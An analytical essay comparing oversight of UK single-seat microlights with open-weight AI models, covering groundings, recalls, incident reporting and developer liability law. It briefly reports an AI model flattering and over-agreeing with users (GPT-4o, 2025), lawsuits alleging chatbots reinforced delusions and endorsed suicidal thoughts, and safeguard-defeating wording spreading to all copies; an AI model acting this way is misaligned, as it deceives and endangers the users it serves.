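Every SSDR microlight must be on the CAA's register. According to the BMAA, its owner must display the registration marks on the airframe and on a fireproof metal plate, so investigators should be able to identify the aircraft even after a fire. They can then use the register to find the owner, and the CAA can use it to contact other owners of the same type.

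The commander of an aircraft must also notify the AAIB of any accident or serious incident by the quickest means available, according to the UK Flight Safety Committee's *Accident and Serious Incident Reporting* (2019). If the commander is dead or incapacitated, the operator must do it. The duty does not depend on a permit, and the AAIB has reported on SSDRs as light as the Dragonlite Fox, which has a maximum take-off weight of 200 kg.

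Some owners don't cooperate fully with investigators. The AAIB's *Rans S6 ESD XL G MZBU* (2025) describes an owner who thought the event was not reportable and did not supply all the documents investigators asked for. That aircraft had a permit, so the LAA could provide maintenance records from its files, including work sheets that lacked the required inspector's signature. No association has to keep such records for an SSDR.

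Once someone has found a fault, the associations can warn other owners. The BMAA publishes service bulletins for individual aircraft types and some for all types, such as one on sails weakened by sunlight and another on a fuel filter that needed modifying. But an SSDR owner may never read them, and no inspector will ask about them at the end of the year.

### Powers to stop a flight

The CAA can stop an unfit aircraft from flying under article 257 of the Air Navigation Order 2016. It can direct the operator or pilot not to make a particular flight, or any other flight of a kind it specifies, until it withdraws the direction. This power applies even if the flight would break no other rule, so it covers aircraft that need no permit. Officials may also enter and inspect any aircraft, and detain one after giving a direction.

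The weakness is that someone has to notice the problem first. An inspector might find a cracked strut in a permit aircraft during its yearly inspection, but officials may not hear about the same crack in an SSDR microlight until the aircraft crashes.

Article 248, also in *Prohibited behaviour, directives, rules, powers and penalties*, lets the CAA prohibit or limit an operation for whole classes of operator. The power is not tied to permits, so the CAA could probably use it against a dangerous type of SSDR. A 2024 CAA safety directive offers a little support for this reading. It requires carbon monoxide detectors in piston-engined aircraft that carry certain passengers but excludes single-seaters, according to *SD-2024/001*, a notice from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA). The CAA would hardly have needed to exclude them if its directives could never apply to them.

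### The Scorpion, the Pathfinder and the Sirocco

The BMAA warns buyers about three single-seat types that the authorities grounded after fatal accidents: the Southern Aero Sports Scorpion, the Huntair Pathfinder Mk II and the Midland Ultralights Sirocco 377GB. It considers all three dangerous unless suitably modified.

The Scorpion's problems appeared quickly. Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 245270* (2020), a user-written entry, describes three crashes between 27 June and 23 August 1982 that killed three people and seriously injured another. Investigators found that the main structure twisted too easily and that the detailed engineering was poor. The manufacturer, which had built 30 to 40 Scorpions, went into liquidation soon afterwards, so owners could not expect it to correct the design.

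The Sirocco had a longer history of warnings. Its French manufacturer learnt that the tailplane could flutter (vibrate violently in the airflow), and in 1987 it strongly recommended fitting balance weights. British aircraft never received them, and the AAIB could not establish why. After a fatal tailplane failure in 1995, the BMAA made different changes compulsory. Some owners carried them out badly, and in 2000 the type was grounded until inspectors had checked every aircraft. The Sirocco that crashed in 2004 had passed that check.

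The repair had introduced a new fault. Sliding the new wooden ribs into the tailplane scraped off some of the glue meant to hold them, and nobody could see the poor joint from outside. Ten days after the 2004 crash, the BMAA suspended the permits of all the remaining British Siroccos. Only about 14 had ever been built in the UK, so the suspension covered about a dozen aircraft at most.

The method of grounding matters now that single-seaters need no permit. The BMAA believes that the CAA grounded the Scorpion and the Pathfinder under its power over unfit aircraft, and that neither type can legally fly today. It doesn't say the same of the Sirocco. The AAIB's account suggests this is because the Sirocco was grounded by suspending its permit, which no longer stops an aircraft that doesn't need one. If no other ban applies, an owner could legally fly a Sirocco again unless the CAA judged it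 unfit and issued a new direction.

### A compulsory repair and its limits

The CAA can require a particular repair to an aircraft with a permit. Under article 41 of *The Air Navigation Order 2016*, the permit stops being in force when the CAA orders an inspection or modification needed for airworthiness, and comes back into force once the work is completed satisfactorily.

On 1 June 2022, a pilot started the engine of a Pegasus Quik, a two-seat flexwing, at East Fortune in Scotland. The engine went straight to high speed, and about nine seconds later the aircraft was in the air. It crashed in a neighbouring field, and the pilot died eight days later. The AAIB (2023) concluded that he had probably started the engine with the hand throttle open.

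The manufacturer had already introduced a switch in 2003 that prevents the engine from starting unless the hand throttle is closed. New Quiks came with the switch by default, but it remained optional. According to the AAIB's *Pegasus Quik, G-CCPC* (2024), the switch would have prevented the accident.

In September 2023 the manufacturer reclassified the switch as compulsory, and in November the AAIB recommended that the CAA enforce this. The CAA's *Accident involving a Pegasus Quik (G-CCPC) at East Fortune Airfield, East Lothian* records that the CAA accepted the recommendation in February 2024. Before ordering owners to fit the switch, it worked with the BMAA to make sure the manufacturer's instructions were complete and correct. It issued the order on 18 December 2024, two and a half years after the accident and 21 years after the switch became available. Owners had 25 flying hours or six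 months to comply, whichever ended sooner.

The AAIB also follows up its recommendations in public. Its *Pegasus Quik, G-CCPC* (2026) sets out each response and whether it was judged adequate. One recommendation concerned a design rule that lets the front seat of a flexwing have only a lap strap. The CAA agreed in early 2024 that the rule should change, but in June 2026 it still had to hold a working group meeting and a public consultation.

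The order to fit the switch does not appear to bind SSDRs, because they have no permit for it to suspend. CAA's *Mandatory Permit Directive 2024-003* (2024) applies to aircraft "operating on a UK CAA Permit to Fly", and CAA's *Mandatory Permit Directives* (2012) describes such directives generally as actions for owners and operators of permit aircraft. Neither document mentions an exemption for SSDRs.

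The directive covers electric-start versions of the Pegasus Quantum, the two-seater that the BMAA uses as its example of a possible SSDR conversion. An owner who keeps both seats must fit the switch, but one who removes the second seat and gives up the permit apparently does not have to, even though the engine can run away in the same way. The CAA could still use its power over unfit aircraft, but it would have to show that the particular aircraft was unfit, whereas a permit directive covers the whole type.

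Similarly, US owners of light-sport aircraft, a category of small recreational aeroplanes, need not follow a manufacturer's safety directives, although the FAA strongly encouraged them to do so in a March 2026 bulletin.

### Correcting a hosted model

A developer that runs its own model can act much faster than the CAA. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and found that the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It began restoring the previous version three days after completing the update. Users didn't have to install anything and couldn't keep the faulty version.

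The developer can also keep records of what the model did and block customers who misuse it. These powers raise privacy concerns and work only if the developer is willing to use them, but they cover every step from finding a fault to correcting it.

With open weights, the developer can publish a corrected version and ask people to use it. That makes the correction optional, as the Quik's switch was for 21 years. A careful company may install the new version within a day, but a hobbyist may never hear of it, and someone who wants the harmful material the old model produces has a reason to keep it.

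### The withdrawal of Stable Diffusion 1.5

Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image model that Runway published in 2022, shows how little withdrawing a model can achieve. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that a public dataset used to train such models contained links to more than 1,000 confirmed images of child sexual abuse. He recommended that, where feasible, websites stop distributing models based on version 1.5 that lacked added safety measures.

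Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from its Hugging Face page in August 2024 without publicly explaining why. Programs that fetched the weights from that page stopped working until someone pointed them to another copy. Volunteers soon posted a copy on the same website under a nearly identical name, and people who had already downloaded the file could keep using it. The model was still among the most popular starting points when Hawkins and colleagues published their study of deepfakes in 2025.

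The withdrawal may have discouraged some new users, and it ended Runway's own distribution of the model. A car manufacturer can recall a model by writing to registered owners and repairing their cars. Runway could not do the same because it had no list of the people who held copies and no way to change their files.

### Losing track of altered versions

Altered versions are even harder to trace, because a warning about the original reaches their users only if they know where the model came from. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) maps how 1.86 million models on Hugging Face derive from one another. It found that documentation tended to get shorter from one generation to the next, while licences tended to become more permissive, often in breach of the original terms.

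Licence restrictions can also be lost when people build models into software. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, followed licences from models to the applications that used them. In 35.5 per cent of these steps, developers replaced restrictive terms with a permissive licence. If the original licence forbids using a model for medical advice, a programmer who downloads a later version may see no such restriction and have no reason to suspect one.

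Family trees like these also rely on what people choose to declare. A model's true origin may still be visible in its weights, because fine-tuning usually changes them only slightly. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues developed statistical tests of whether two models began from separate training runs, and correctly identified every related pair among 21 open-weight models (*Independence Tests for Language Models*, 2025). Such tests are the closest thing a model has to an aircraft's fireproof plate. They identify the model's ancestor but not the person using it, and the investigator needs the weights to run them, while the victim of a deepfake usually has only the picture.

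### How copies multiply a small risk

The SSDR limits restrict the harm that one aircraft can do. The harm from all of them together also depends on how many there are:

expected harm = number of copies × chance that each causes harm × size of the harm.

The figures below are invented. In them, each copy of the model causes harm far less often than each aircraft does, and far less harm each time.

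| | 100 aircraft | 1 million copies of a model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that each causes harm in a year | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Size of the harm | £1 million | £10,000 |
| Expected harm from each, per year | £1,000 | £1 |
| Expected harm from all, per year | £100,000 | £1 million |

Together, the copies do ten times as much harm as the aircraft, even though each copy is a thousand times safer than an aircraft. The total would fall to £100,000 only if the expected harm from each copy fell to 10p a year.

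Cost limits the number of aircraft, because someone has to buy or build each one, store it and learn to fly it. Copying an AI model takes minutes and costs almost nothing, so a model whose danger per copy is below a set limit could still do a great deal of harm in total. Officials setting that limit would need to estimate how widely the model will spread.

Copying also multiplies benefits. If each copy were worth £20 a year to its user, a million copies would bring £20 million of benefit against £1 million of harm. The calculation is therefore no argument against releasing a useful model, but it shows that a low risk per copy is not enough to justify an exemption.

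#### One flaw in every copy

Identical copies also tend to fail together. If a million copies instead failed independently, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious failure in a given year, there would be about 1,000 failures. The total would nearly always be between 900 and 1,100, so an insurer could price the risk.

Now suppose that every copy has the same hidden flaw, and that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that something sets it off everywhere, such as a change to a website that all the copies consult. The average is still 1,000 failures a year, but there would be a million failures in one year out of 1,000 and none in the others. An insurer that covered all the users could go bankrupt that year.

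Real models fall between these extremes because people ask them different questions and connect them to different tools. Aircraft of one type also share design flaws, but they differ in workmanship and wear. The two fatal Sirocco failures were nearly nine years apart, so people had time to act after the first, although their repair didn't work. If someone finds wording that defeats an AI model's safeguards and publishes it, others can use it against every unmodified copy the same day.

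Identical copies do help investigators. Investigators can run the same model thousands of times and observe how it fails, rather than piecing together wreckage, provided that they know which version the user had, what instructions it received and which tools it could use. A fault they find in one copy will be in all the others.

### Reporting AI incidents

As of late 2026, AI incident-reporting rules cover few sub-threshold models. The EU's and New York's rules mostly apply only to models above the higher compute thresholds, and New York's are not yet in force. California's SB 53 gives the developers it covers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It encourages but does not require those developers to report incidents involving their smaller models.

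The way a small model is used can still trigger a reporting duty. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as some that assess job applicants, to report serious incidents regardless of compute. But companies now have longer to comply with those rules, which don't cover many ordinary uses of small models.

An SSDR microlight is exempt from design approval, but its pilot must report an accident just as an airline captain must. An AI model that falls below the thresholds is exempt from both the heavier safety duties and the duty to report incidents. That makes it harder to find out whether the thresholds are in the right place, because official reports would be unlikely to show it if small models began to cause serious harm.

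The duty to report an aircraft accident falls on the pilot, who was present when it happened. For an AI incident, the duty falls on the developer, who is usually not present if the model is open-weight and may learn of the incident from a newspaper or not at all. California also lets members of the public report critical safety incidents, which helps, but a victim may not know which model was involved.

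Investigation is another gap. The AAIB publishes its findings about individual accidents so that other owners can learn from them. Starting in 2027, California's emergency services office will publish anonymised annual summaries. These may show trends, but users will learn little from them about a particular fault.

An exemption for small models could keep the duty to report while dropping other duties. Regulators could require businesses that use a model of any size to report any death or serious injury it contributes to, along with the model's version and the changes they made. Businesses would have almost nothing to do until something went wrong. This would not work for people who cause harm deliberately, because they don't intend to report themselves.

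### Partial remedies

Some precautions can partly substitute for a recall, mostly because they take effect before the weights spread or make copies harder to find.

#### Releasing a model in stages

A developer can offer a model as a hosted service for a few months before publishing its weights, while it can still correct faults for every user. This trial can reveal common problems but could easily miss rare ones. If the harm in the table occurs once a year in every 10,000 copies, a three-month trial with 10,000 users would produce an average of 0.25 cases, with a 78 per cent chance of none. The trial also can't show what people will do once they can alter the weights.

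OpenAI tried a version of this in 2019, when it published four sizes of its GPT-2 language model between February and November, smallest first. In August, before OpenAI had published the largest model, two graduate students published their own version of that model. Restricting early access to selected people can also fail. Meta limited its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and the weights were circulating publicly about a week later.

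#### Registers and marks

A public register of models could record who published each version, a digital fingerprint of the file and a contact for reporting faults. Users could sign up for warnings, much as microlight owners can follow the BMAA's bulletins. The register would cost little, and companies that depend on a model would probably want it. But it would list only designs, while the aircraft register lists each machine and its owner. People can also see when an aircraft has no registration marks, but nobody can see an unregistered file on a home computer.

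Watermarks in a model's output could help trace harmful images. The original Stable Diffusion software added an invisible watermark to its images, but users could turn it off by removing one line of code. Watermarks built into the weights are harder to remove, though further training may weaken them. They are most useful for identifying images from people who aren't trying to hide anything.

#### Removing models from websites

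Most people find models through a few large websites, so removing a model from those sites can reduce its use even when copies survive elsewhere. Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, under pressure from payment companies. Users then moved many of them to Hugging Face. Emanuel Maiberg of the news site 404 Media counted more than 5,000 there that July in *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

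That is about a seventh of the almost 35,000 variants that the Oxford researchers found across the two websites. The counts used different methods, and some variants may have moved to private groups, so availability probably fell less than it appears. Even so, a person who has to search private groups for a model of a neighbour is more likely to give up than one who can find it in a minute on a popular website.

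#### Repairing what the model can damage

When nobody can correct the model, people can sometimes protect its targets. If a small model can find a flaw in widely used software, the software's maker can repair the flaw, which protects users from any copy of the model or human attacker that tries to exploit it. A developer that discovers this ability before release can warn software makers and give them time to make repairs. However, a repair protects only the users who install it, and an attacker with the model may find the next flaw first.

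The IWF gives technology companies digital fingerprints of known child abuse images so they can block further copies. A newly generated image has no fingerprint on the list until an analyst has seen it. When the target is a person's face, there is also nothing to repair.

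## Developer liability for released AI models: current law and proposals to limit it

The effect of a liability exemption would depend on how much liability developers have now. In England, someone hurt by a downloaded AI model would already struggle to claim against its developer. In the European Union, commercial developers are strictly liable for defective software they place on the market from 9 December 2026. American courts are still deciding whether an AI model is a product.

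### Negligence claims in England

No English statute deals specifically with harm caused by AI. On 7 July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), which the Ministry of Justice backs, published its view of how existing law applies (Freshfields, *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms*, 2026). It concluded that England needs no special liability regime for AI. The statement does not bind judges, but the law firm Mishcon de Reya expects them to find it persuasive (*AI and liability*, 2026).

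Companies that deal with each other can agree by contract who is liable. Someone who downloads free model weights usually has only a licence, which typically disclaims all liability, but English law doesn't let a business exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence. A bystander has no contract with the developer and would normally have to sue in negligence. This means proving that the developer owed a duty of care, fell below the proper standard and caused a foreseeable loss.

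The first step is the hardest for victims of a general-purpose model. A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, a law firm's account of the statement, gives the example of a tool that helps radiologists read scans. Its developer may owe patients a duty if it should have known that errors were likely, harmful and hard for radiologists to spot. The developer of the underlying general model probably owes no duty for uses it could not foresee or that others did not test properly. Such a model has so many uses that a victim may struggle to show that a particular one was foreseeable. But nearly any chatbot will get medical questions, and a court might find that its developer should have foreseen them.

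It is even harder to hold a developer liable for deliberate misuse. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* reports the UKJT's view that an independent wrongdoer breaks the chain of causation, so the developer is not liable. The taskforce allows for a rare exception, saying it is "not impossible" that a developer could be responsible for creating a source of danger if it released a model without suitable safeguards and knew what harm people could do with it. But it compares the developer of a general-purpose model to a knife manufacturer, who knows that some customers will commit violent crimes.

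A&O Shearman doubts the comparison because misuse of an AI model could do far more serious and widespread damage. It also cites a 2021 case in which the Court of Appeal thought there was at least an arguable claim against a shipbroker that had sold a ship for scrap, knowing it would probably go to the dangerous breaking yards of Bangladesh. Even so, in England, a woman whose neighbour uses an open model to make sexual images of her is unlikely to get compensation from the developer.

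Developers who keep improving their software may take on more responsibility. In a 2023 case, the Court of Appeal thought it arguable that the developers of open-source cryptocurrency software owed duties to the currency's owners, because they corrected errors in the code. The UKJT suggests that an app developer is more likely to owe a duty if it has issued updates to address risks. These views seem to give developers a reason to abandon a model after release, but A&O Shearman thinks they have a stronger reason to maintain it, because failing to fix a known fault makes harm more likely and may itself be careless.

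Victims would also have to prove causation. Experts can rerun a model to see how it responds, and English judges can draw conclusions against a defendant who failed to keep records. The judges' power helps victims mainly against companies that host their own models. When someone runs an open-weight model at home, any record of the conversation is on that person's computer, so it would be unfair to blame the developer if the record is missing.

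### Software and the 1987 Act

Negligence matters because strict liability probably doesn't apply. The *Consumer Protection Act 1987* covers defective goods, and the UKJT thinks AI generally falls within it only as part of a physical product. The Society for Computers and Law's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) reports that most standalone AI services remain outside the Act. If a model steering a robot mower injures someone, the mower's manufacturer could be strictly liable, but the model's developer probably wouldn't be if the same model ran on a laptop and gave dangerous advice about mowers.

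This may change. The Law Commission's *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) describe the Act as "no longer fit for purpose", partly because of AI. In October 2026 the Law Commission provisionally proposed to

- count software and AI systems as products,
- treat a download as a form of supply,
- presume a defect, unless the producer disproves it, where the evidence is exceptionally difficult,
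- clarify who is liable after a substantial modification,
- extend the ten-year limit on claims to 25 years for harm that takes a long time to appear.

The commission's list of key proposals includes no exemption for small models. The commission expects to publish its final report in late 2027, and Parliament would then have to legislate before strict liability could apply to downloaded models in England.

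Northern Ireland is due to change its law sooner, adopting the new EU rules by 9 December 2026, according to *Product Liability reform*, an article by the law firm CMS. A person in Belfast could then have a strict-liability claim over downloaded software that a person in Liverpool doesn't have.

Political pressure in Westminster favours more liability for developers. *Guardrails for growth* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026), a report by MPs published in November, lists ten gaps in British AI policy, including inadequate liability and redress and weak safeguards for irreversible releases. The October budget promised a consultation next year on who should be liable for cyber breaches, according to *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches* (Martin, 2026). However, the committee notes that American and Chinese firms develop most of the leading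 models, including open ones, outside British jurisdiction, so winning a case would not be the only difficulty.

### Strict liability in the European Union

Under the European Union's new Product Liability Directive, software is a product however the supplier delivers it, including as a download or a cloud service, and AI developers are manufacturers. In English law, it is unclear whether software counts as a product.

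A claimant must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but the Directive makes this easier. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and it presumes a defect if the company refuses. If proof is excessively difficult for technical reasons, the claimant needs to show only that the product was probably defective or that the defect probably caused the damage. The court then presumes this unless the company proves otherwise.

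Compensation under the Directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and the loss of private data. It covers financial loss only when that loss results from one of these harms, so a family that pays too much tax because of a model's advice has no claim under the Directive.

#### The open-source exclusion

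According to the recitals reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*, non-commercial open-source software is excluded to avoid hampering innovation and research.

Giving a model away isn't enough to qualify for the exclusion, because the Directive's definition of commercial supply includes products supplied "free of charge". A company that publishes weights to attract customers to its cloud service is probably supplying them commercially, while a student who shares a model as a hobby probably isn't. Unlike a compute threshold, the exclusion takes no account of size or capability, so it could cover a powerful model from a university but not a tiny one from a start-up.

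It is less clear which open-weight models count as open-source. The recitals describe open-source software as having openly shared source code that anyone may run, copy, study and change. Many developers publish weights but keep the training code private, and some licences forbid particular uses. A developer might also argue that weights do nothing until someone loads them into a program, so on their own they are information, like the "mere source code" that the recitals say is not a product. A claimant could answer that people download weights to run them.

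Even when the exclusion applies, a business that builds a hobbyist's model into its own product is liable if the model makes that product defective. But people hurt when someone runs the hobbyist's model directly would have to rely on national negligence law, which the Directive leaves in place.

#### Small software companies

The European Parliament's *New Product Liability Directive* lists an amendment suggested during the negotiations that would have exempted small software makers altogether if another company was liable for the damage. The directive's final text is narrower. It allows a manufacturer that builds a small firm's software into its product to agree by contract not to recover compensation from that firm.

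This arrangement protects the small firm, and the victim can still claim the full amount from the manufacturer. It works less well for openly published weights, because their developer may never have spoken to the companies that use them. A licence might include such a waiver, but someone who runs the model at home isn't a manufacturer with customers to compensate.

An EU country could not go further and exempt every model below a threshold from these claims. The Directive forbids national laws that limit a company's liability to the injured person, so the EU would have to amend it. A UK-wide exemption would probably face the same obstacle because of Northern Ireland.

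The EU has done less about claims based on fault. It withdrew a proposed AI Liability Directive that would have made them easier to prove. In October 2026, Jahangir interviewed Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps the withdrawal left and the case for trying again (*Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*).

### Lighter duties under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act also treats open-source developers leniently by excusing some of them from documentation duties, but it doesn't protect them from claims for damages. A company could therefore have fewer documentation duties because its licence is open, but still be strictly liable because it published the model as part of its business.

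The two laws affect each other. Under the Directive, a court presumes that a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the harm that occurred. When fewer of these rules apply to a developer, claimants will more often have to prove the defect by other means.

### The American cases of 2025 and 2026

American product liability is mainly state law, and courts have traditionally hesitated to treat software as a product, as Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* explains. The most important recent ruling came in May 2025, when a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss Megan Garcia's claim against Character Technologies over the death of her 14-year-old son. The company ran an app of conversational characters. According to Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product?*, the judge reasoned that the app is a product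 if the alleged defect lies in its design, but not if it lies in the ideas or expressions within it. A missing age check would be a design defect, while a character's opinion about death would be harder to treat as one.

Garcia also sued Google, arguing that it had supplied a component of the app, and the Center for Humane Technology's *Legal Milestone in AI Accountability* reports that the judge let claims against Google continue. By the same reasoning, a developer could be sued over an app that someone else built on its model. AI Laws' *What the Megan Garcia case tells us about AI Liability* takes the ruling as a sign that existing law is flexible enough for AI. But at that stage a judge decides only whether the claims could succeed if the alleged facts are true, and the parties later agreed to settle.

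Other courts need not agree. Legal Theory Blog's *Duffourc on Liability for Product Behavior* (2026) summarises an article by Mindy Duffourc, who found that one state classified a gambling app as a product and another did not. Duffourc also argues that AI fits poorly into the usual test for defects, because a court can examine a bolt's fixed condition, but an AI system exhibits behaviour, which courts are used to judging only in people and organisations.

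Several groups of cases could clarify the law. In California, courts have consolidated claims that ChatGPT reinforced users' delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts, according to National Law Review. OpenAI has described ChatGPT there as a "software based service", and the product liability claims could fail if a court accepts that description. In Florida, OpenAI is asking a federal court to dismiss three lawsuits over a 2025 mass shooting at a university. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports the company's argument that a chatbot is not liable when someone uses factual information to commit a crime. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes eight more complaints from state attorneys general and five from private plaintiffs, all from October.

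The First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects speech from government restriction, could stop many of these claims. The American Enterprise Institute's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* argues that it covers what chatbots write. If courts agree, most claims over a model's words would fail unless the words met the strict test for inciting unlawful acts.

All of these cases concern services run by companies, which chose the safeguards and could have changed them at any time. The developer of an open-weight model can argue that it saw no conversations and controlled nothing after release. But it would find it harder to argue that it only provides a service, because it hands over a file for other people to keep and use, much as a manufacturer hands over a product.

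### Four bills on developer liability

American legislators have proposed both shielding developers from liability and making them easier to sue. The descriptions below cover early versions of four bills, none of which applies only to models below a compute threshold.

The federal RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would give developers immunity when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use AI in their work. In return, a developer would have to publish a model card and the instructions that shape the model's behaviour, and explain the model's known limits to professional users. A developer would lose this immunity if it acted recklessly or failed to keep the documents up to date.

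Under California's SB 813, a bill from State Senator Jerry McNerney, the state would authorise private bodies to inspect AI developers who volunteered for certification. Certified developers would have a defence against some claims for injury or property damage.

Illinois's SB 3444 would protect developers of models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train from liability for the most severe harms, including the death or serious injury of at least 100 people. A developer would qualify if it had published safety and transparency reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Oddly, because the protection would cover only the most severe harms, a developer could be liable for seriously injuring 99 people but not 100.

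By contrast, the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products under federal law. Injured people could sue over a defective design or a missing warning, and developers could not use contracts to escape liability.

| Bill | Developers covered | Effect on a small open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| RISE Act | Any size | Immunity, but only for professional use |
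| SB 813 | Any that obtain certification | A defence, if the developer can afford certification |
| SB 3444 | Frontier only | None |
| AI LEAD Act | Any size | Easier to sue over |

Both federal bills lapse on 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends, unless it passes them first. The present status of the two state bills is uncertain. More recently, senators of both parties have instead pushed to make companies that develop or use advanced AI civilly and criminally liable for its misuse, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

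The RISE Act is the closest of the four to the microlight rules, because it depends on trained users. A doctor has a licence and usually insurance, and knows far more about the patient than a model's developer does. However, the person at risk is the patient, who is more like a passenger than a pilot. The bill addresses this by preserving the patient's claim against the doctor. An exemption for every small model would lack this safeguard, because most people who download one are not professionals and carry no insurance for it.

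### The case for removing liability

The best economic argument for limiting liability applies to free models. A company that sells a product can raise its price to cover the risk of lawsuits, but a developer who gives a model away collects nothing from its users. Suppose a free translation model is worth £50 a year to each of 10,000 people, or £500,000 in total, and causes £20,000 of harm a year. Society is much better off with the model, but a developer who had to pay the £20,000 and received none of the £500,000 would lose money by publishing it.

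The EU accepted a version of this argument when it excluded non-commercial open-source software. Much of the industry also values open models. Writing on Techdirt in July, Masnick (2026) described an open letter against restricting them, which Nvidia organised and OpenAI and Google signed after some delay. Masnick thinks restricting these models would damage the wider AI industry. The letter was about bans and limits rather than lawsuits, but a developer who fears a ruinous lawsuit may withhold a model even if publishing it is legal.

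A negligence rule doesn't remove that fear, because a careful developer can still face an expensive lawsuit. Beech had to defend many claims over crashes that investigators had not blamed on its aircraft, and a student could not afford to defend even one. Clear immunity would let a judge dismiss such a case before the costs became serious.

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the American policy writer Dean Ball made the best-known proposal for replacing liability with something more predictable. He suggested that developers certified by approved private bodies should be protected from liability for their customers' misuse. Because he was writing about the largest developers and made the protection conditional, his argument supports a rule like SB 813 better than it supports unconditional immunity for everyone below a threshold. Certification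 could also cost a small developer more than insurance would.

The last argument is that users know what they are using a model for, and the developer doesn't. A translator knows whether the text is a menu or a medicine label, and can check the label more carefully. If the developer pays for every mistake, the translator has less reason to check. The American aircraft owners took more care after losing the right to sue, which is some evidence for this, but they were trained pilots whose own lives were at stake. The argument is weakest when someone other than the user gets hurt.

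### The case against

Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights takes the opposite view in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). It found that large AI developers already have "far too much freedom" to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems. Those organisations often have less power and money and are less able to spot risks. The committee concluded that whoever is best able to prevent harm should be responsible for preventing it. Complete immunity for developers would conflict with this principle whenever a fault was in the original model, because one correction before release could have protected every user.

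Supporters of an exemption can fairly reply that the committee was criticising large and powerful companies, while they want to help small developers. But Google and Microsoft also publish models small enough to run on a laptop, and an exemption based on compute would protect them as fully as it would protect a student. Adding a revenue limit, as New York did for its safety duties, would help to target the exemption, but people harmed by small companies' models would still go without compensation.

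Victims would lose little from immunity if the developer is a student with no money to pay damages, but much more if it is a company with assets or insurance. This is a reason to treat hobbyists and companies differently, as the EU's rule does. A compute threshold does not distinguish between them.

Lawsuits also bring facts to light. Meetali Jain, one of Garcia's lawyers, welcomed the Florida ruling because it recognised a mother's right to hold technology companies to account in court. If Garcia's case had gone to trial, the companies would have had to disclose how they designed and tested the app. Immunity lets a court dismiss a case before that stage, which saves developers money but also keeps evidence from the public. A rule that made developers publish their test results could replace some of that evidence, but developers would have to disclose only what the rule specified.

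In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the American law professor Gabriel Weil argues that developers should face strict liability and pay extra damages when a smaller accident shows that they were risking a disaster too large for anyone to compensate. That reasoning is much less relevant to a model that really cannot cause a disaster. It becomes relevant again if the threshold fails to keep up with better training methods, because an exemption would then cover dangerous models whose developers had no financial reason to look for the danger.

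Existing law may already give careful small developers much of the protection they need. A developer who takes reasonable care is not negligent, and in England the developer of a general-purpose model may not owe a duty of care at all. Immunity from negligence claims would save legal costs, but otherwise it would mainly benefit developers who had been careless.

### One accident under four rules

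To compare the possible rules, suppose a small company publishes an open-weight model that falls below the threshold. A man who has poured bleach into a blocked drain asks the model what to try next, and it recommends an acid cleaner. The mixture gives off chlorine gas, which injures him. The gas also spreads through a shared vent and injures a neighbour, whose losses come to £200,000.

The bottles carried warnings against mixing the products, so a court would find the man careless. He has £15,000 in savings and no insurance that covers the claim. Before release, the company could have run a £20,000 safety test that would have found this fault and others like it. Those faults could be expected to cause £100,000 of harm across all the model's users, so the test would have been well worth running.

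#### Full immunity

The neighbour can sue only the man, who can pay at most £15,000, which leaves the neighbour with £185,000 of losses. The man bears the cost of his own injuries. The law gives the company no financial reason to run the test, though the company may want to run it to protect its reputation. Users have a strong reason to check the model's advice, but those who most need to check it often don't realise it could be wrong.

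#### Conditional protection

Suppose the company is immune if it runs a standard set of safety tests, corrects the serious faults they reveal and publishes the results. If the tests cover household chemicals, the company finds the fault and there is probably no accident. If they don't, the company can ignore household chemicals and still be protected, and the neighbour is no better off than under full immunity.

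This design therefore depends on who chooses the tests and how often they update them. A disclosure rule alone would be weaker. A company could truthfully publish a card saying it had not tested the model on household chemicals, and the neighbour, who never saw the card, would still receive no compensation.

#### Negligence only

The neighbour must show that a reasonable developer would have tested for this fault. That seems a fair argument, because people obviously ask chatbots about cleaning. If the argument succeeds, the company has to pay and may recover a little from the man. If the company had run a sensible test that missed the fault, the neighbour would get only the man's £15,000.

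With £100,000 of expected harm, the company has a financial reason to run the £20,000 test if victims would recover more than a fifth of their losses in damages. They might recover less if many never learn which model gave the advice, or if courts rarely find that general-purpose developers owe a duty of care. Negligence also works only for precautions that a court can assess. A court can ask whether the company ran a test, but would have trouble deciding whether it should have chosen different training data.

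#### Strict liability with insurance

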